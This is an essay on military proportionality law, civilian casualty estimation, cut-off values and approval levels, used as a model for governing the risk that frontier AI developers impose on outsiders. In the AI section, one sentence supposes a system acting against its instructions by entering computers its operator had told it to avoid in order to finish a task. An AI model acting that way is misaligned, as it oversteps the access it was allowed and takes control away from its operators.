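# Military rules for expected civilian harm, and whether they could govern the risks AI developers impose on outsiders

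## The proportionality rule in war and the question for AI developers

The law of war allows armed forces to carry out some attacks that they know will kill civilians. The main limit is the proportionality rule, which bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. To apply the rule, staff in some armed forces estimate how many civilians a strike may kill or injure and compare the estimate with a preset number. If the estimate is higher, a more senior officer or official decides whether to strike. Companies that develop AI also expose people to risks they never agreed to, and each company mostly decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

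Both cases raise the question of who may decide, and by what procedure, that a benefit makes it acceptable to knowingly expose outsiders to possible death. Armed forces have had to answer this question in writing, under a treaty and with criminal trials as a possible consequence.

### What the rule forbids

The wording comes from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(5)(b) classes disproportionate attacks as "indiscriminate" attacks, which the treaty bans. Article 57 uses the same wording to bar "those who plan or decide upon an attack" from launching one that would break the rule. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the ban on indiscriminate attacks binds it as customary law. Judges of the International Criminal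 Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) confirmed that status in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of the general who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo.

The word "expected" means that an attack is judged by what the attacker had reason to foresee beforehand, so a strike can break the rule without killing anyone, or comply with it despite killing many. According to the tribunal's summary of the case, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges cited Germany's declaration that a decision must be judged on the information available at the time, without hindsight. They applied this principle against the defendant in one shelling incident. Although half the victims were soldiers, the judges found the attack disproportionate because excessive civilian losses were clearly foreseeable when the attackers planned it.

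Suppose planners see a one-in-ten chance that fifty people are sheltering beside a bridge. A risk analyst would multiply the probability by the harm and call the result, five deaths, the expected harm. The treaty's word "expected" does not mean an average in this sense, and the treaty does not settle whether the commander should weigh five deaths, weigh fifty, or treat the shelter as empty because it probably is. This gap is tolerable when planners can watch the shelter for another day, but harder to accept when the concern is a small chance of a very large loss, as it often is with AI.

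"Incidental" harm is a side effect of an attack aimed at something else. Harm can be incidental even when the attacker is certain it will happen, since the corresponding war crime, discussed below, covers people who attack "in the knowledge" that incidental deaths will follow. Incidental harm also includes injuries and damage to civilian property, so the commander has to weigh more than expected deaths.

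Commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against a "concrete and direct" military advantage. A general hope that the bombing will help win the war is too vague to count. Some useful effects do not count either. In 2000, a committee advising the ICTY prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia took the view that neither civilian morale nor a broadcaster that merely builds support for the war effort is a legitimate target.

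### How much is excessive

The treaty contains no number and no exchange rate between lives and military gains. The ICTY committee offered two easy cases. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that its residents knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not protect an ammunition dump. Between these lie comparisons of unlike things, and the committee listed what remained unsettled about them:

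- what relative values to give to military advantage and civilian harm
- what to include in the totals
- over what time and area to measure
- how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops in order to spare civilians

Experts do not agree on what "excessive" means. In April 2007 Wright, attending a course for US Army lawyers, asked whether there was any consensus from a panel of an Israeli military legal planner, a legal adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and an American commentator. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was unreasonable. Boogaard (2019), in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, notes an argument, based on the word's ordinary meaning, that harm slightly larger than the advantage may still not be excessive because the imbalance is not extreme. On that reading, an attack could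 be lawful even if it failed a cost-benefit test.

Since no formula exists, the law relies on an imagined decision-maker. The Galić judges considered what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. That test is mainly about foresight. The better-known phrase, the "reasonable military commander", comes from the ICTY committee and is about values. The committee's members thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian injury and military advantage alike, and they gave the weighing to the commander. They expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases but saw room for argument in close ones. Under both tests, the attacker is held to a standard of reasonableness, and the civilians at risk have no say in how much weight their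 injuries receive.

Criminal law sets a higher threshold, so a commander can break the proportionality rule without committing the corresponding war crime. The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the treaty that created the permanent war-crimes court in The Hague, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The Protocol's rule has neither "clearly" nor "overall". *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* presents the argument that the drafters deliberately added both words to make the crime harder to establish than a breach of the treaty rule. Footnotes in the court's *Elements of Crimes* also make the crime harder to establish. The advantage need not be close to the target in time or place, so long as the attacker could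 foresee it. The accused must also have made the value judgement personally, and the court must assess that judgement on the information the accused had at the time.

### Distinction and precautions

Lawyers keep the proportionality rule apart from two neighbouring duties, and people outside the field often run the three together.

Distinction is the duty never to aim at civilians. No military advantage, however large, justifies an exception. Earlier ICTY judgments had described the offence as targeting civilians when military necessity did not justify it, but the judges in Galić rejected that wording because the treaty text contains no such exception. The attacker may weigh civilian harm against military advantage only after establishing that the target is a military objective. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite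 military advantage. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must assume that they are. Proportionality can still be relevant to distinction, because some attacks are so disproportionate that a court may infer that civilians were the real target.

Attackers must take precautions to reduce civilian harm even when the expected harm would be proportionate. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, planners must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning where circumstances permit. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. For example, a strike on a command post might kill three passers-by at noon and nobody at midnight. Three deaths might well be proportionate to the military advantage, but the noon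 strike is still unlawful if the attacker could feasibly wait until midnight without losing any of that advantage. According to an ICRC report on an expert meeting, incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. The proportionality rule therefore limits the harm that remains after precautions, and does not entitle planners to cause harm up to that limit.

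The duty continues during the attack. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight, too late for the crew to divert the bomb, and it hit the train. The aircraft circled back and launched a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and that bomb hit the train too. At least ten people died. The ICTY committee regarded the bridge as a legitimate target and saw no basis for investigating the first bomb. The crew knew about the train when they launched the second. The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in doing so, but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

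For a few targets, the treaty largely bans attacks instead of having commanders weigh civilian harm against military gain. Article 56 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. An exception applies only if the installation gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. The drafters evidently did not want commanders to decide case by case whether a military gain justified flooding a valley, and the same reasoning recurs wherever the possible harm is catastrophic.

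### One attack and a whole war

The proportionality rule applies to single attacks. It belongs to the *jus in bello*, which regulates how states use force. Whether a war is lawful, or worth the harm it does, falls under a separate body of law, the *jus ad bellum*, which regulates when states may use force. The *Elements of Crimes* makes this separation explicit for the war crime of disproportionate attack, which "does not address justifications for war". A pilot fighting for an aggressor therefore obeys the rule if he hits an ammunition dump and harms no civilians, while a pilot fighting in self-defence breaks it if he flattens a village to kill a sentry.

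The split exists for a practical reason. The ICTY committee recounted that in the 1950s some people argued that forces fighting for the United Nations need not follow the same rules as their enemies, because they represented the good side. People stopped making this argument once they recognized that the law would do little good without a certain crude reciprocity. Each side believes its own cause is just, so if the rules were looser for the just side, both sides would follow the looser rules.

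This leaves a gap, because a campaign may consist of hundreds of strikes, each defensible, that together kill a great many people. In the Kupreškić judgment of January 2000, ICTY judges suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between legality and illegality might cumulatively violate international law. The committee was wary of this idea. NATO had flown 10,484 strike sorties and killed about 500 civilians, and the committee held that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because they accumulate. It read the judgment as calling for an overall assessment of all the civilian victims against the goals of the campaign, but did not say who should make that assessment or when.

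The treaty also does not specify how senior someone must be to approve a given amount of expected harm. It places the duty on those who plan or decide on an attack, and armed forces set the required rank in their own orders. These orders include casualty cut-off values, which Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, gives as an example of turning legal judgement into numbers.

### Third-party risk from frontier AI

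Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A third party means someone exposed to a risk who neither chose it nor takes part in the activity that creates it. An AI company's customers have accepted its terms and get something in return, while a third party may never have heard of the company. Misuse is the most familiar way third parties come to harm, as when a user asks a system for help in breaking into a hospital's network and patients suffer. Accidents can also harm them, as when a system doing legitimate work on a power company's software makes an error that cuts off a town's power. A system may also act against its instructions. For instance, to finish a task, it might enter computers that its operator had told it to leave alone.

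How much of this risk is acceptable and who should decide are open questions. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an example of a possible limit, under which a system must not increase by more than a given number of percentage points the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. The paper recommends that companies define such limits for now, but describes regulators as ultimately the most legitimate actors to do so. Most current limits are in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that developers write for themselves.

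A military commander planning an attack and an AI company planning a release face a similar decision. Each wants to go ahead, foresees possible harm to people who have no say, and must judge beforehand whether the benefit warrants it. The comparison covers only the structure of the decision, because releasing a model is not an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against an adversary. Judging one attack is also separate from judging the whole war, and a similar separation would apply to AI. A rule for judging single releases would take for granted that companies should be building such systems, and a series of acceptable releases could add up to a risk that nobody had approved.

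The proportionality rule applies to one attack at a time, so it fits AI releases less easily. A strike is over in seconds, at a known place, whereas millions of people may use a released model for months. In that respect, releasing a model seems more like adopting a new weapon than carrying out a strike. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not limit how many civilians the weapon may later harm; the state must make that judgement for each attack.

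## Estimating civilian casualties before a strike

A commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only after someone has estimated the harm. US forces call this step collateral damage estimation. When a target is well away from civilians, staff may only need to measure a distance. For strikes that pose more danger to civilians, they estimate casualties as a single number and compare it with a preset cut-off.

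The procedure appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for all US forces. It was restricted to official users, but the Pentagon later released it under freedom-of-information law. The 2009 edition merged a 2007 manual on estimating casualties with a separate policy on places that forces must not attack. The 2015 edition added lessons from the campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and against Islamic State.

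Three versions followed, including ones from May 2021 and July 2024. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites the 2024 version, and students still learn the same five levels of analysis and fill in a casualty worksheet. The syllabus does not list the current numerical thresholds, which may differ from the 2015 figures.

The course takes about 40 hours. Students must score at least 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails either repeats the whole course. NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands run schools that use the same course materials. The Department of War's watchdog reports that the training continues, although the Pentagon's wider programme for limiting civilian harm has lost staff and funding (DoW Inspector General, 2026).

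When a target may soon disappear, aircrew or a forward observer, rather than a trained analyst, can make a quick estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "a degraded mode" and want at least one certified analyst among the people who approve such a strike.

### No-strike lists

Part of the work happens before anyone proposes a target. The senior US commander for each region keeps a no-strike list of places that forces must not attack, mostly because the law of war protects them. The list sorts facilities into two categories:

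- The more sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, and the property of aid organisations. It also includes dams and any plant that could release toxic chemicals.
- The other category covers much of ordinary civilian life, such as homes, markets, stadiums, power and water supplies, banks, and food stores.

When a site's function is in doubt, the rules generally favour protecting it. Commands may list a site that seems to be at risk before verifying what it is. Staff must assume that a school or clinic on a military base serves its normal purpose unless someone confirms otherwise. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on the earlier edition, put buildings of unknown function in the second category.

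A listed site can lose its protection. If fighters store weapons in a school, the command may reclassify it as a target, but must first take it off the list and change its database record. For a hospital, the Geneva Conventions also require a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the attacker may strike only if the warning goes unheeded.

The no-strike list bars forces from aiming at a listed site, but not from striking something next to it. If a clinic stands beside an ammunition store, the clinic stays on the no-strike list while the store goes on the target list. The estimate for the strike on the store then includes the danger to the clinic.

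At this stage, people outside the armed forces can help correct the military's records of locations, but they have no say in how much harm to the people there is acceptable. Aid organisations and civilian agencies can report where they work, and commands can expect these reports by phone, fax, email or in person. Staff must check the recorded locations for errors such as wrong coordinates or one building listed under several names.

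### The five questions

Before a strike, someone has to answer five questions, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as the core of the method. In simplified form they are:

1. Has the target been positively identified?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
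4. If not, how many civilians is the attack likely to injure or kill?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher level of command?

The analyst who estimates the harm must confirm that someone else has identified the target. Without that confirmation, the process stops. This check matters because, according to a footnote in the instruction, misidentified targets cause most incidents of collateral damage.

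Analysts look for ways to reduce the harm (the third question) before they estimate casualties (the fourth), which fits the legal duty to take feasible precautions. They can consider only options that would "still accomplish the mission." Restrictions on an attack can make it less likely to succeed or more dangerous for the crew, and the commander has to balance those risks against the risk to civilians.

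The fifth question combines a legal judgement, whether the expected harm is excessive, with an administrative check, whether to refer the decision upwards. A casualty estimate is enough for the administrative check, because staff need only compare it with the cut-off value, but it cannot settle the legal judgement, because the calculation does not measure military advantage. The instruction's appendix on casualty analysis states that the estimate answers the fourth and fifth questions, but its version of the fifth includes only the administrative check.

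### Levels 1 to 4

At the first four levels, analysts measure distances and do not count people. They draw a hazard area around the target, where the chance of injury or damage would be unacceptable, and look for civilians or protected sites within it. If there are none, the result is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the result is "high" and the analysts move to the next level. Each new level assumes a more restricted attack, which is meant to shrink the hazard area until it contains no civilians or protected sites.

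| Level | What the analyst examines | Standard for a "low" result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target and its surroundings, using one distance for almost any non-nuclear weapon | Under 10 percent chance of a serious wound |
| 2 | The surroundings again, assuming a guided weapon | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | The effects of a particular weapon | Same as level 1 |
| 4 | The effects under tighter restrictions, and the types of building nearby | Under 1 percent structural damage |
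| 5 | The number of people likely to become casualties | Estimate no higher than the cut-off value |

A low result at level 1 places no restrictions on how the attack is carried out. From level 2 on, a low result applies only if the attack keeps to the restrictions the analyst assumed. The result also depends on current information, so satellite or aerial images should be no more than 90 days old. A commander may extend this to 180 days if nothing suggests the area has changed.

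Analysts must make a level 5 casualty estimate for some targets even when no neighbouring building is in danger. These include dual-use facilities, such as some power stations, which serve both military and civilian purposes. Civilians inside count as potential casualties even though the building is a lawful target. Analysts must also make an estimate when the enemy is using civilians as human shields, or when the attack could release a toxic plume that no restriction would prevent.

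The 10 percent standard assumes a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. At level 4, the standard uses damage to buildings as a stand-in for injury, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that people indoors are hurt mainly by collapsing structures and debris. They acknowledge that the effects of debris thrown by a blast have not been properly measured, although forces have seen it endanger civilians.

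The instruction also gives the level 4 standard in two ways. The main text limits the extent of structural damage to less than 1 percent, while a summary table limits the probability of such damage to less than 1 percent. A reader of the public text cannot tell which standard the underlying distance tables use.

People can still be hurt in a strike with a low result. A chart in the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing has "no" beside casualties for levels 1 to 4, but the written standard allows each person at the edge of the hazard area a chance of serious injury just below 10 percent. The standard limits individual risk, the chance of harm to the most exposed person, but not collective risk, the expected total number of people harmed.

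The difference matters when there is a crowd. Suppose 200 people are standing just outside the hazard area and each has a 5 percent chance of a serious wound. On average, ten of them would be seriously wounded. The result would still be low, because the test at these levels doesn't depend on how many people are outside the area. This invented case is harsh, since real risks fall with distance, but any rule that limited only the danger to each person would have the same gap.

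### The casualty estimate

At level 5, analysts estimate the number of casualties for each building or outdoor area that the earlier levels could not clear. The formula is:

**casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

To find a building's affected area, the analyst multiplies its length, width and number of floors, then multiplies the result by the share of the building inside the hazard area. The share is rounded to a multiple of 5 percent. In the instruction's example, a 1,500-square-foot building with a quarter of its space affected contributes 375 square feet.

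The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a table of typical densities for different kinds of place, including houses, schools, restaurants and factories. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces these tables for the regional commands. Each kind of place has separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The public instruction contains only a blank template, so outsiders cannot check the densities.

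Local knowledge can replace the standard figure. Forces may have watched a building long enough to learn when people come and go, which the military calls its pattern of life. An estimate refined this way is valid only while forces keep that information up to date.

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected space whom the analyst counts as casualties, and it is set at either 1.0 or 0.25. The factor is always 1.0 for people outdoors and for people in a targeted dual-use building. For other buildings, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the hazard distance, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches the building.

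This makes the calculation quick but coarse. With no value between the two, a small change in a measured distance can quadruple a building's estimate. The fourth question, as the Joint Staff phrased it in 2009, also covers civilians "injured or killed", so six expected injuries would produce the same number as six expected deaths.

Finally, the analyst adds up the estimates for all the affected places. The analyst also adds civilians whom the enemy has forced or tricked into acting as human shields, and shields whose status is unknown. Specialist agencies supply separate figures for toxic releases and floods. The analyst then rounds the total up to the next whole number.

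### A worked example

The densities and the cut-off value of 5 in this example are invented. A planned strike endangers two buildings. Building A has a large affected area but is near the edge of the hazard area, so its casualty factor is 0.25. Building B has a smaller affected area but is closer to the target, so its factor is 1.0.

| | Affected square feet | People per 1,000 sq ft at night | People per 1,000 sq ft by day | Casualty factor | Night estimate | Day estimate |
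|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Building A | 3,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Building B | 600 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | | | 6 | 1.35, rounded up to 2 |

The night calculation is 3 × 4 × 0.25 = 3 for building A and 0.6 × 5 × 1.0 = 3 for building B. The night total of 6 exceeds the cut-off, but the day total of 2 does not, so the analyst would record a low result with the restriction "Day attack only".

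The restriction reduces the expected harm without changing the target or the weapon, because fewer people are in the two buildings by day. In a district of offices and schools, more people might be present by day, and the same procedure would then favour a night attack.

The answer depends heavily on the density table. If both buildings hold three times as many people as the table suggests, the night estimate rises to 18 and the day estimate to 4.05, which rounds up to 5. A day attack still passes, because an estimate equal to the cut-off counts as low. The day estimate would exceed the cut-off only if the densities were more than about 3.7 times the table's figures. Every available time would then fail, the result would be high, and the decision would normally go to a more senior authority.

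An error in the table can therefore triple the expected harm without changing the formal result. In the original case, a commander might see a day estimate of 2, which leaves a comfortable margin. With the corrected densities, the estimate would be 5, which leaves no margin, but the strike would still be labeled "low". A commander who sees only the label would miss the difference, as would one who sees the original estimate but does not know that the densities are wrong.

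The casualty factor also affects the estimate. If a new measurement showed that part of building A was in the inner half of the hazard distance, its factor would rise from 0.25 to 1.0. The night total would then be 15 instead of 6, with the same people in the building. The day total would be 3.6, or 4 after rounding, and would still pass.

### What the estimate leaves out

The calculation describes a strike that goes to plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the method does not account for several ways in which events may turn out differently:

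- A weapon may malfunction or miss because of an unforeseen delivery error.
- Pedestrians, cars or other passers-by may enter the area unpredictably.
- The strike may set off a secondary explosion, for example in stored weapons or fuel.

The terrain may also differ from the rolling ground and soft soil that the standard distances are based on. Weapon effects can reach significantly further on flat, open ground.

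Because of these omissions, the casualty estimate differs from the expected harm a risk analyst would calculate. Suppose there is a one-in-fifty chance that a malfunction sends the weapon into a crowd and injures 100 people. The worksheet has no line for this possibility, which adds two expected casualties and would raise the unrounded day figure in the worked example from 1.35 to about 3.35.

The worksheet also has no column for the probability that people are present. It therefore gives no standard answer for the earlier example of a shelter beside a bridge, with a one-in-ten chance of holding fifty people. An analyst could use the usual population density for that type of building or replace it with local information, but the formula does not weight possible numbers of occupants by their probability.

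Other features raise the estimate. The density tables use standard maximum figures, the hazard distances are rounded up, and analysts may base the calculation on the weakest nearby building. This caution may offset some of the omissions, but not necessarily all of them. For example, a generous estimate of how many people live in a house does not account for the chance that the weapon hits a different house.

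The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a level 5 estimate must "never be portrayed as a precise 'casualty count'". They also want commanders to hear about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any measures used to reduce the harm. But the worksheet produces one number for each period of the day, with no range, and staff compare that number with the cut-off. The commander may learn of the uncertainty in a briefing or a note without it affecting who has to approve the strike.

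Analysts do not have to use the method for tank guns, machine guns and many aircraft cannon, although the proportionality rule still applies to attacks with these weapons. The method does not cover nuclear weapons, and live-fire training has separate rules that allow less risk.

In 2015, US forces also had no joint method for estimating the civilian harm that cyber operations might cause. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to develop methods around the same five questions, but recognised that the number of links between two computer systems, or similarities in their code, might be a better guide than physical distance. Damage could also spread through networks that soldiers and civilians share. Harm from an AI system could spread in the same way, and a hazard area drawn on a map would be of little use for estimating it.

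### The French version

France uses the same five levels. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), a doctrine from the French armed forces' joint centre for concepts and doctrine (CICDE), describes its method as fully interoperable with US and NATO methods. Its estimates also exclude civilians who appear suddenly and unexpectedly. The estimate informs the decision-maker and helps to identify who that person should be, but it does not authorise or forbid a strike.

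CICDE warns that failing to follow the procedure, intentionally or not, could expose the responsible authority to severe military or criminal penalties. By contrast, the American instruction states that its method neither increases nor reduces anyone's obligations under the law of war. It also says the method should not be read as evidence of customary law, partly because the method can include policy limits stricter than the law requires.

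French planners must make a particular effort to consider indirect harm, such as the effect on a hospital when a strike destroys the power station that supplies it. The American worksheet has separate estimates for hazards such as toxic plumes and floods, but no entry for patients harmed by a power cut. The worked example would therefore give the same result even if the target supplied electricity to a hospital.

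The American and French methods differ most clearly in the level of risk they allow at the first four levels. The 2015 American instruction sets its standards at 10 percent and 1 percent. In France, the Defence Staff chooses the acceptable risk to civilians for each theatre of operations, and the doctrine gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples. Analysts then keep the risk constant from level 1 to level 4 by adding restrictions to the attack. At level 5 they can no longer do so, and the person who authorises the strike must understand that it will cause collateral damage.

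The French examples differ by a factor of a hundred, and measuring blast or fragments cannot determine which is right. Engineers can calculate the distance at which a bystander faces a 1 percent risk, but somebody with authority has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

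## Cut-off values and levels of approval in armed forces

A cut-off value limits a commander's delegated authority to decide that the expected civilian harm from a strike is acceptable. The commander may approve strikes with estimates up to that value and must refer any others to someone more senior, who can still approve them.

The cut-off value does not separate lawful attacks from unlawful ones. Suppose it is 5. A strike that would kill four civilians to destroy one empty truck is below the value, but the deaths would almost certainly be excessive, so a commander who ordered it would break the proportionality rule. A strike that would kill eight civilians and stop a rocket crew from firing on a city is above the value but may well be lawful.

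The cut-off value also does not limit how many deaths a senior official can approve. With a cut-off of 5, the US Secretary of Defense could still approve a strike expected to kill 50 civilians after judging the harm proportionate. In US usage, a value of zero means that a commander needs permission for every strike expected to kill at least one civilian, not that such strikes are banned.

### The chain of approval

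Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President or the Secretary of Defense sets the cut-off value for each operation in the rules of engagement, which tell forces when and how they may use force. If they give no guidance, a combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for a region or a worldwide function, may set the value. A higher headquarters may add stricter limits, so a strike can count as "high" even when its estimate is below the cut-off value.

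In the worked example above, the commander could attack by day without asking anyone. If the day estimate had also exceeded the cut-off of 5, the commander would have needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless orders had delegated that power.

The exception for delegation is broad because the instruction does not limit how far down the chain of command the power may be delegated. For instance, an operation's orders could let a general in the field approve estimates up to 10 and the regional commander approve estimates up to 20, and leave anything higher to the Secretary.

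In an alliance, the approval a strike needs can also depend on which country carries it out. According to the Joint Staff briefing of 2009, strikes in Afghanistan by US aircraft followed US rules of engagement, and strikes by other countries' aircraft followed other rules.

To avoid holding up urgent attacks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that an estimate should not be the only reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. The method also does not restrict self-defence, for example when troops are already under fire. A commander with a high estimate and a target about to disappear therefore has conflicting guidance, which the rules of engagement for that operation have to resolve.

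### Sensitive targets

A target is "sensitive" if the estimate is above the cut-off, and the proposed strike then goes to the Secretary or the President through a process called sensitive target approval and review. A strike with a low estimate can enter the same process if the possible harm to civilians, the political consequences or other serious effects would exceed thresholds that commanders normally set in advance in the rules of engagement.

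Some triggers have little to do with the number of casualties:

- The weapon's effects would cross a national border, and planners cannot prevent it.
- The attack would hit a canal that stands above the surrounding land and could create an environmental hazard.
- The President or the Secretary has designated the target as sensitive because of the strategic risk.

A strike on a radar post in uninhabited land just inside a border might be expected to cause no casualties, yet fragments landing on the other side could draw a neighbouring state into the war. If expected casualties alone determined who must approve a strike, the local commander could authorise this one.

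The public knows what triggers a review but little about how reviewers decide. The instruction that governs the process was secret, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) index of directives. The officers whose authority the criteria limit also help set them. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, by the watchdog group POGO, cites joint doctrine under which combatant commanders typically set the criteria.

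### Values in American wars

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traces the cut-off to the first day of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. He told the trade publication Defense Daily in 2021 that a drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians. Gersten's team was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away.

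Gersten said that some months later US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. If the value was six and four people were present, a commander could go ahead, and the lawyers would have to drop their objections. This is one participant's memory after 20 years, but if it is right, the number began at least partly as a way to free commanders from such objections.

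Most publicly known cut-off values for later wars come from officials who spoke to journalists or investigators. The sources for the 2003 invasion of Iraq are a general's briefing, which The New York Times reported and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn relayed, and an investigation by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. Military Times reported several other values in 2016.

| Operation | Reported value | Source |
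|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 invasion | 30 | Dawn; Human Rights Watch; Defense Daily |
| Iraq, from 2007 | As high as 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Islamic State, until late 2016 | 0 for most targets | Defense Daily |
| Islamic State, early 2016 | Around 10 in some areas | Military Times |

These figures may not all measure the same thing. For Iraq in 2003, Human Rights Watch described the limit as 30 casualties, which normally includes the injured, while Dawn described it as 30 deaths. A limit of 30 deaths is looser, because attacks that kill people usually injure others too.

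Commanders in the 2003 air war needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. According to the general's briefing, they proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld approved all of them. A senior Central Command official, however, told Human Rights Watch that staff had begun with more than 11,000 aim points, then dropped many and changed the plans for others to reduce the harm. They ended with 24 to 28 targets of particular concern, briefed these up to President Bush, and struck 20. The two accounts may cover different sets of strikes, since the official described a planned list and the general's figure may include targets that emerged during the war.

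The procedure was weakest when commanders were in a hurry, because without a proper estimate of the harm they could not tell whether a strike exceeded the cut-off and needed higher approval. US forces launched 50 rapidly planned strikes at Iraqi leaders, and a Pentagon source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all of them because it thought there was too little time.

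In the campaign against Islamic State, the United States moved from a nearly uniform cut-off to a sliding scale. Six defence officials told Military Times that the number of civilian casualties allowed depended on the location and on the value of the target. A strike could carry more risk to civilians if it would prevent Islamic State fighters from doing greater harm. Several areas had a limit of up to 10, although the most senior of the six spoke of limits of 10 or more in parts of Ramadi, an Iraqi city where there was heavy fighting. Such an area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could last a few hours.

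The higher numbers in these reports applied to particular places and people, so the value could still have been zero for "most" targets. Gersten recalled that it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

The level of approval also changed. From late 2015, the Pentagon let Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the campaign, approve targets that had previously needed Central Command's permission. Officials explained that some targets would disappear in the time it took to get permission. The riskiest missions still needed White House approval.

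### Why the Pentagon dropped the numbers

In 2018 the Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful", and the department described the change as a lesson from the campaign against Islamic State.

Retired officers gave fuller reasons. Gersten argued that a number agreed in advance cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat, and that commanders spend their careers learning to make this judgement. David Deptula, a retired general who directed the air operations centre in 2001, objected in particular to a cut-off value of zero. He said that the law permits some strikes that are certain to kill civilians, and that refusing all of them prolongs a war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

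Deptula's argument assumes that the strikes ruled out would have shortened the war, but he offered no evidence for this in the article. His argument also counts more against setting the cut-off at zero, or rarely granting exceptions, than against having a cut-off.

Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises the Dutch civilian-protection group PAX, also thought the values had served little purpose, but for a different reason. He said the Pentagon did not check its estimates against the deaths that followed, so nobody knew whether the estimates that staff compared with the cut-off were accurate.

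Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, also had a low opinion of the estimates but wanted to keep the cut-offs as a check that made commanders think about the people on the ground. He would have worried less about losing them if the military had measured civilian harm well and learned from its errors, but it had not. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the cut-off value a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about how much civilian harm was acceptable.

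Woods and Holewinski have the stronger argument. A bad estimate of civilian harm makes a cut-off unreliable, but a commander without a cut-off relies on the same estimate and has less reason to discuss it with anyone. Garlasco said that a wider programme of training, planning, tracking and investigation had replaced the cut-off values. Those measures may well protect civilians better than the cut-off values did, but they do not in themselves require a commander to refer a particular strike to a superior.

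### Lower approval levels since 2025

Levels of approval outlasted the numerical values. Under President Biden, some strikes still needed permission from senior officials at the White House or the Pentagon. CBS News compared the system to one from the Obama years, in which seven decision-makers, including the President, had to agree to a strike in Yemen or Somalia. A combatant command could typically authorise a strike on its own to defend US or partner forces in imminent danger.

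In February 2025 the Trump administration lowered the level of approval required for many airstrikes and raids, as Lamothe reported for The Washington Post. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed the change on social media. *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that commanders could now carry out strikes without case-by-case approval from Washington. A White House spokesman, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025), said the administration would not let "Biden-era bureaucracy" keep the armed forces from doing their job.

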